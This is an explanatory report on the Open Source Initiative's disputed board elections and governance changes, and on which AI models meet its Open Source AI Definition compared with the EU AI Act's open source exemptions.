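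The OSI used a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Affiliates cast 47 valid ballots for two seats, so a candidate needed 16, just over a third, to be sure of a seat. Individual members cast 148 valid ballots for one seat, so a candidate needed 75, just over half. When a candidate is eliminated, their votes pass to each voter's next choice.

If the OSI removes a candidate before the count begins, the results don't show how much support that candidate had. A member who ranked Fontana first and Smith second would appear to have ranked Smith first. A ballot that ranked only Fontana might be among the 11 individual ballots that the OSI reported as empty, though some of those may have been submitted blank.

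The OSI had been more open about election results in 2023. When Anne-Marie Scott won an affiliate seat that year, the Apereo Foundation (2023), which she chaired, could link to the full results, including her 79% in the fourth round. In 2025, a representative of a Hong Kong affiliate asked for the original count in the forum thread *Announcing the new directors of OSI board*, and FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025) reports on a petition for the same thing. Kühn and Fontana discussed the matter in a thread on the news site LWN, *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only* (2025), whose full title adds that the advice in the ballots should be public. That seems right, because the board could have published the full count and still declined to appoint anyone who rejected its agreement.

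An LWN reader argued in *Everything hinges on the real vote tally* (josh, 2025) that people would probably have dismissed most of the other irregularities if the excluded candidates had received only a tiny share of the vote. A strong result would have shown the board that many of its supporters wanted a change of direction. Without the count, nobody outside the OSI can tell which happened. A participant in the OSI's forum, replying to the *2026 OSI Elections Update*, saw no major problem that would have changed the outcome, but outsiders cannot check this either. Even a full count could not show how Faraone would have done, or who else would have run if the OSI had advertised the right seats.

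### Bryant pauses the elections

On 15 September 2025, the Open Source Initiative (2025) announced that Maffulli would leave in October to do more work on open source AI and data governance. The board appointed Bryant, a former OSI director and US policy director, to run the organisation while it looked for a successor.

According to the Open Source Initiative's September minutes (2025), the board discussed how to maintain continuity because the terms of Hinds, Justin Colannino and Catharina Maracke were all due to end that October, when the executive director was also leaving. Colannino left, but Hinds and Maracke stayed, and the Open Source Initiative later listed Maracke's term as running to September 2026.

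In January 2026, Bryant asked the board not to hold that spring's election, for three reasons recorded in the Open Source Initiative's minutes. Only one of the three staff members who had run previous elections still worked there, which made mistakes more likely. A new executive director was about to start and would find it hard to settle in while the board was also changing. And in Bryant's view, public elections had not produced the more representative board the OSI had hoped for. The board agreed to the pause, with Josh Berkus voting against, and set up a working group to recommend a better system by September.

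The Open Source Initiative's public explanation, *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), was harsher about the elections. Bryant called them "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". The 2025 figures support the claim about a small group better for individual members than for affiliates. Only 159 individuals voted, although the organisation claims to speak for open source worldwide. But Kühn had counted about 76 affiliates, so if each had one ballot, nearly two thirds of them voted.

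Kühn had already said that ending the votes would be better than running them badly. Kühn objected to giving members the impression of a power they did not have. Most nonprofits let their boards choose new directors, and Kühn had no objection to that, partly because a company can dominate a members' vote by buying memberships for its employees.

Readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) were divided. One pointed out that Debian has held binding elections for its leader for about as long as the OSI has existed, and thought the OSI should have begun its review right after the 2025 dispute. Another replied that a Debian leader is not comparable to the board of a US nonprofit, and that volunteer directors are right to take their time. A third had twice run for the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which had a similar mix of seats and similar trouble for years.

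### The governance review and the present board

Suehle chaired the new Governance Working Group. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026) lists its other initial members as Scott, Hinds, Piana, Maracke and Gaël Blondelle. All six were sitting directors reviewing how their own board is chosen. Bryant had promised a plan for public input. At the February 20 meeting, the board also extended the terms of Scott and Chris Aniszczyk to October 2026, since no election would fill their seats.

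The group's public update, the Open Source Initiative's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), came out on 2 December, about two months after the recommendations were due. By then the OSI had changed the dates it gives for directors' terms, which differ between its April list and its November pages for affiliate and appointed seats.

| Director | Role in November 2026 | Joined | End of term, April list | End of term, November list |
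|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Suehle | Vice chair | March 2025 | March 2028 | February 2032 |
| Anne-Marie Scott | Treasurer | April 2023 | March 2026 | February 2030 |
| Gaël Blondelle | Secretary | January 2024 | October 2026 | December 2030 |
| Sayeed Choudhury | Vice secretary | January 2024 | October 2026 | December 2030 |
| Thierry Carrez | Director | August 2021 | March 2027 | February 2028 |

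Each new date is six and a half to seven years after the director joined. Either the board has lengthened its terms or the OSI now lists the latest date by which each director must leave. Affiliates voted in 2023 on a three-year term for Scott, and the listed end date is now almost four years later without another vote.

Hinds left the board in September 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's list of former directors. Berkus had left in March, and the organisation says Smith took over from Berkus as chair of the licence committee. On the April list, Smith's term ran to March 2027 and Piana's to March 2028.

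### O'Brien and the salons

O'Brien became executive director on 15 April 2026. The Open Source Initiative (2026) describes a career of nearly 25 years that included running the teams that manage open source work at PayPal, the job site Indeed and the bank Capital One. O'Brien had once run for an individual seat on the OSI's board.

FOSS Force observed at the time that O'Brien had not yet given an opinion on the OSAID. In the Open Source Initiative's *Hello From The New Executive Director*, O'Brien wrote that the OSI had "done great work to kick off the process" of creating a definition, and promised that the work would continue in the open, with community input. That is an unusual description of a text the board had approved eighteen months earlier, and it suggests O'Brien regards version 1.0 as a beginning. O'Brien also wrote that the OSI had needed to describe openness more effectively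 for models, weights and datasets, but did not propose any change to the text or say whether developers should have to release their training data.

Money may limit how much the OSI can do. In January, the board noted in its minutes that the OSI's financial runway was short because the next grant from the Sloan Foundation, which had helped pay for the OSAID consultation, was late. O'Brien called the team small and made its financial sustainability a priority.

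The main forum for discussing the definition is now the Open Source AI Salons, a series that began the day after a conference where O'Brien gave a talk on the state of the OSI. The OSI invited a small group of experts from universities, companies, government and civil society to examine the OSAID's impact and "shape its practical application across sectors", and asked them not to share the registration link. Shaping its application could equally mean writing guidance on the existing text or drafting a new one.

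The Open Source Initiative also invites other organisations to co-host events in the series. Critics of the first consultation complained about closed discussions and unclear rules, though an invitation-only meeting can be a sensible way to start. If the salons lead to a revision, keeping O'Brien's promise of an open process will require letting those critics see and challenge the draft before the board votes. In early December 2026, the OSI's website still showed version 1.0.

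## Which AI models meet the definition, and what does it change in law?

The OSI does not certify AI models, so there is no official list of those that meet the OSAID. Volunteers found five in 2024, and a few later models were released with roughly what the definition requires. Many of the best-known "open" models come with little more than their weights. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open source models, but it has its own test for what counts as open source, which a weights-only model can pass.

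### The 2024 validation

The Open Source Initiative gives these results for the systems that volunteers compared with drafts of the definition:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

These results don't quite match the list of 13 systems under review in the OSI's final report. The list includes Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, but the OSI reports no outcome for them, probably because reviewers could not find the documents they needed. It omits StarCoder2, which does have an outcome.

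The only reviewer of Amber and CrystalCoder worked for their developer, LLM360, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. All the reviewers used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, which had a looser data clause than the final text. The five passes are therefore good evidence that developers can release what those drafts required, but weaker evidence that each system meets version 1.0. The OSI says the results "are not certifications of any kind".

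The OSI certifies only licences, as it does for software, partly because of the missing documents and partly because it considers an AI system's developers best placed to list its components and legal terms. But a licence is less conclusive for AI than for software, because checking whether a description of training data is complete takes far more work than checking whether a program comes with source code.

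The OSI still calls particular models open source AI when it wants an example. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Ai2, and observed what the model memorised and forgot. The OSI says this was possible only because OLMo is open source AI.

### Newer candidates

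Soofi S is a German and English language model that a consortium trained in spring 2026 with German government funding. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) promise to release the weights, the training code and an account of how much text came from each source. They give only aggregate statistics for commercially licensed sources. To satisfy the OSAID's rule for obtainable data, an entry would have to name the archive and its seller, rather than just list "licensed news" with a word count. Whether Soofi S complies therefore depends on how precisely its documentation identifies those sources.

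The Swiss model Apertus avoids that problem. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), every training dataset is public, and the developers identify the version they used. They release the weights and code under Apache 2.0, but they also maintain an acceptable-use policy. If that policy binds users, it conflicts with the OSAID's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose. If it is only advice, Apertus has a strong case for meeting the definition.

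Not all the candidates are language models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points to Boltz-1, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Its developers also released its training data.

Large companies have moved closer to meeting the definition. In January 2025, slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open source offices, listed IBM's Granite among many commercial models that did not comply. Later that year, the OSI praised Granite and DeepSeek R1 for gradually releasing more training code and infrastructure, but did not say that either had met the definition.

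### Why an Apache or MIT licence is not enough

An Apache or MIT licence lets people use, change and share whatever the developer releases under it, but it does not require the developer to release anything in particular. A compiled program released under an MIT licence without its source code would not be open source.

The same applies to the spam filter described earlier. Someone who receives only its weights under Apache 2.0 can run it, share it and change the weight for "prize", but cannot find out how the owner chose and labeled the emails, or rerun the owner's training code. Mistral, for example, released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, but the model failed the validation because it lacked required components.

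Licence counts are therefore a poor guide to how many models meet the OSAID. Gabriel Toscano, then a master's student at Duke University mentored by the OSI, searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for those that used the words "open" or "open source", and analysed about 20,000. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) reports that nearly 60% of them had no licence and about 23% used Apache 2.0. MIT was the next most common licence.

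Toscano thought the sample was roughly a tenth of the site, but it was probably closer to a hundredth. Seven months later, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covered about 2.9 million models. Almost 70% had no licence. More than two thirds of the rest, or about a fifth of all the models, had an OSI-approved licence.

Some of the labels are also wrong. RedMonk found that some developers had used Llama to train models they released under Apache 2.0, although nobody can grant rights that Meta withheld. Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "modified MIT" licence, but the modifications make it no longer open source. Toscano found that custom licences often claim to grant the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and then restrict them. One Qwen licence, for instance, limits use in products with more than 100 million active users.

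Counting every model equally also gives abandoned experiments the same weight as models that millions of people use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. It also says that half of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla report have an OSI-approved licence, but warns that this does not mean they meet the OSAID.

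### A threshold or a scale?

At a conference in Amsterdam in 2025, Maffulli called open source a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD have quite different licences, but both are open source because they meet the minimum. In his view, AI needs the same kind of minimum, and a model that falls short of it is not even partly open source.

Many researchers prefer to grade openness. The Model Openness Framework, whose list of components the OSI's working groups used, sorts models into three classes by what the developer releases under open licences. Hatta notes that in Class I, Open Science, the developer releases all 17 components. DeepSeek R1, whose developer published the weights and methods but not the training data, was in Class III, Open Model, in January 2025. The researcher Irene Solaiman has proposed a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open.

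Mozilla supported the OSAID in 2024 and has since also promoted a graded approach. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. It treats data, code, weights and documentation separately, and deliberately does not say how open a system should be. It also holds that nobody can judge a model's safety from the model alone, because the risk depends on the safeguards and moderation around it.

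*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives another reason to consider the parts separately. Reproducing a model requires the training code and data, while repurposing it mainly requires the weights. A regulator worried about misuse and a scientist worried about reproducibility therefore care about different components.

A developer who withholds one data-filtering script fails the OSAID, as does one who publishes only weights, so an engineer learns little from the result about what is missing. A scale gives that detail, but a company can use even a lower level to advertise its model as "open". Even with a scale, a law that exempts open source models needs a threshold for which ones qualify.

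### What the EU AI Act exempts

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open source licence. These systems are finished products, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems used for practices that Article 5 prohibits, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

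Article 53(2) covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act gives the providers of these models four main duties:

| Duty | Does it apply to an exempt open source model? |
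|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Article 54(6) also spares exempt providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require the provider to publish the training code or the training data. According to Recital 104, the last two duties still apply because an open licence may reveal little about the data or about compliance with copyright law.

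Under the guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, limits the number of users or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. The licence may require credit and may require others to share the model on the same or comparable terms. The guidelines also allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

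Under recital 103 and the guidelines, a provider also cannot claim the exemption if people must pay for the model, buy a support contract or hand over personal data to get it. Posting the model on an open repository does not count as making money from it, and the provider can still sell optional support.

None of this helps a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters the model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces in its training. For Soofi S, that is 6 × 3.2 billion × 27 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. It would count as a general-purpose model, but its training would be at about one-twentieth of the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

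Apertus is an example of what the remaining duties involve. Its developers publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template, and a document on transparency and copyright policy. They say neither document asserts compliance with any legal obligation.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, none of which concerns the open source exemptions. The duties for general-purpose models continue.

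In one change that does affect open releases, the amendments ban AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Because these bans are in Article 5, an open source licence does not exempt a system from them. They can cover a system even if its developer never intended such use, as long as the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. However, a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that what counts as reasonable corrective action depends partly on how the developer released the system, and mentions open source releases. This is sensible because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

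The AI Act does not refer to the OSAID. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act was signed on 13 June 2024, more than four months before the OSI announced the definition. Meeting the OSAID therefore does not by itself give a developer any legal benefit under the Act.

### Three models, two tests

The table applies both tests to three models to show how much the tests differ. It assumes that the developers of OLMo and Mixtral publish the information the Act requires about architecture and use.

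| | OLMo | Mixtral | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Weights, training code and training data | Weights, without the training code or data | Weights, without the training code or data |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own, with limits on use |
| OSAID | Passes | Fails because components are missing | Fails because components are missing and the licence restricts use |
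| AI Act's exemption for models | Qualifies | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required | Required |

The tests agree about OLMo and Llama 4. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence, a limit the guidelines explicitly rule out. It also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU. Mixtral and Llama 4 came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

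Mixtral does not meet the OSAID, but it can qualify for the Act's exemption. Mistral can get the exemption without publishing training code or the data information that the OSAID requires, so the Act gives it no reason to publish either. The Act does require a training summary, which narrows the gap a little, but the summary does not have to be detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

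If Ai2 trained a much larger OLMo with more than 10²⁵ operations and published everything, the model would be open source under the OSAID but would normally lose the exemption. A model whose licence forbids only a few dangerous uses would fail the OSAID, but the Commission might accept it. BLOOM, which failed the validation only on its legal terms, could be such a case if the Commission considered its restrictions proportionate.

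Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, makes a better legal case for the OSAID than the one based on the exemption. A company that builds on someone else's model may have to check it for bias, poor data or copyright problems under the AI Act and other laws. The data information that the OSAID requires makes these checks easier, so the definition can help users comply with the law even though the law doesn't mention it.

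### The US debate and official use

In the United States, the debate in 2026 has been about whether to restrict open models at all. In August, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* that Washington was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open-weight and open source AI. The OSI submitted comments to the White House and worked with the G7 on its vision for AI openness. O'Brien argued that restrictions would make it harder for Americans to study and secure open models that the rest of the world would keep using, and would hurt startups before large AI companies.

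This is convincing for models already released, because people abroad have copies. It is weaker for future American models, since a US restriction could keep their developers from releasing the weights.

In September, the OSI joined the Open Forum for AI's call for more American open models. The forum is a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, and the OSI is its policy lead, according to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). The statement covers both open-weight and open source models, so the OSI is defending many releases that fail its own definition. A day later, the OSI published its article on why open weights are not enough. The two positions are compatible, because a ban on publishing weights would stop fully open models too. But the OSI has to explain to policymakers how open-weight and open source models differ while asking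 them to protect both.

Smith and colleagues call the OSAID an "influential reference point", though one of them works for the OSI. Official and government-backed bodies have also used other standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a "fully open" category that requires the data itself, whereas the OSAID accepts a description of it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology for development, has its own definition of open source AI. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), that definition adds requirements such as evidence of ethical uses.

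The Alliance's standard may move further from the OSAID. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study funded by the Asian Development Bank, recommends the Model Openness Framework as the reference for judging how open an AI system is. At the time of publication, the Alliance had not yet recognised any AI system as a digital public good.
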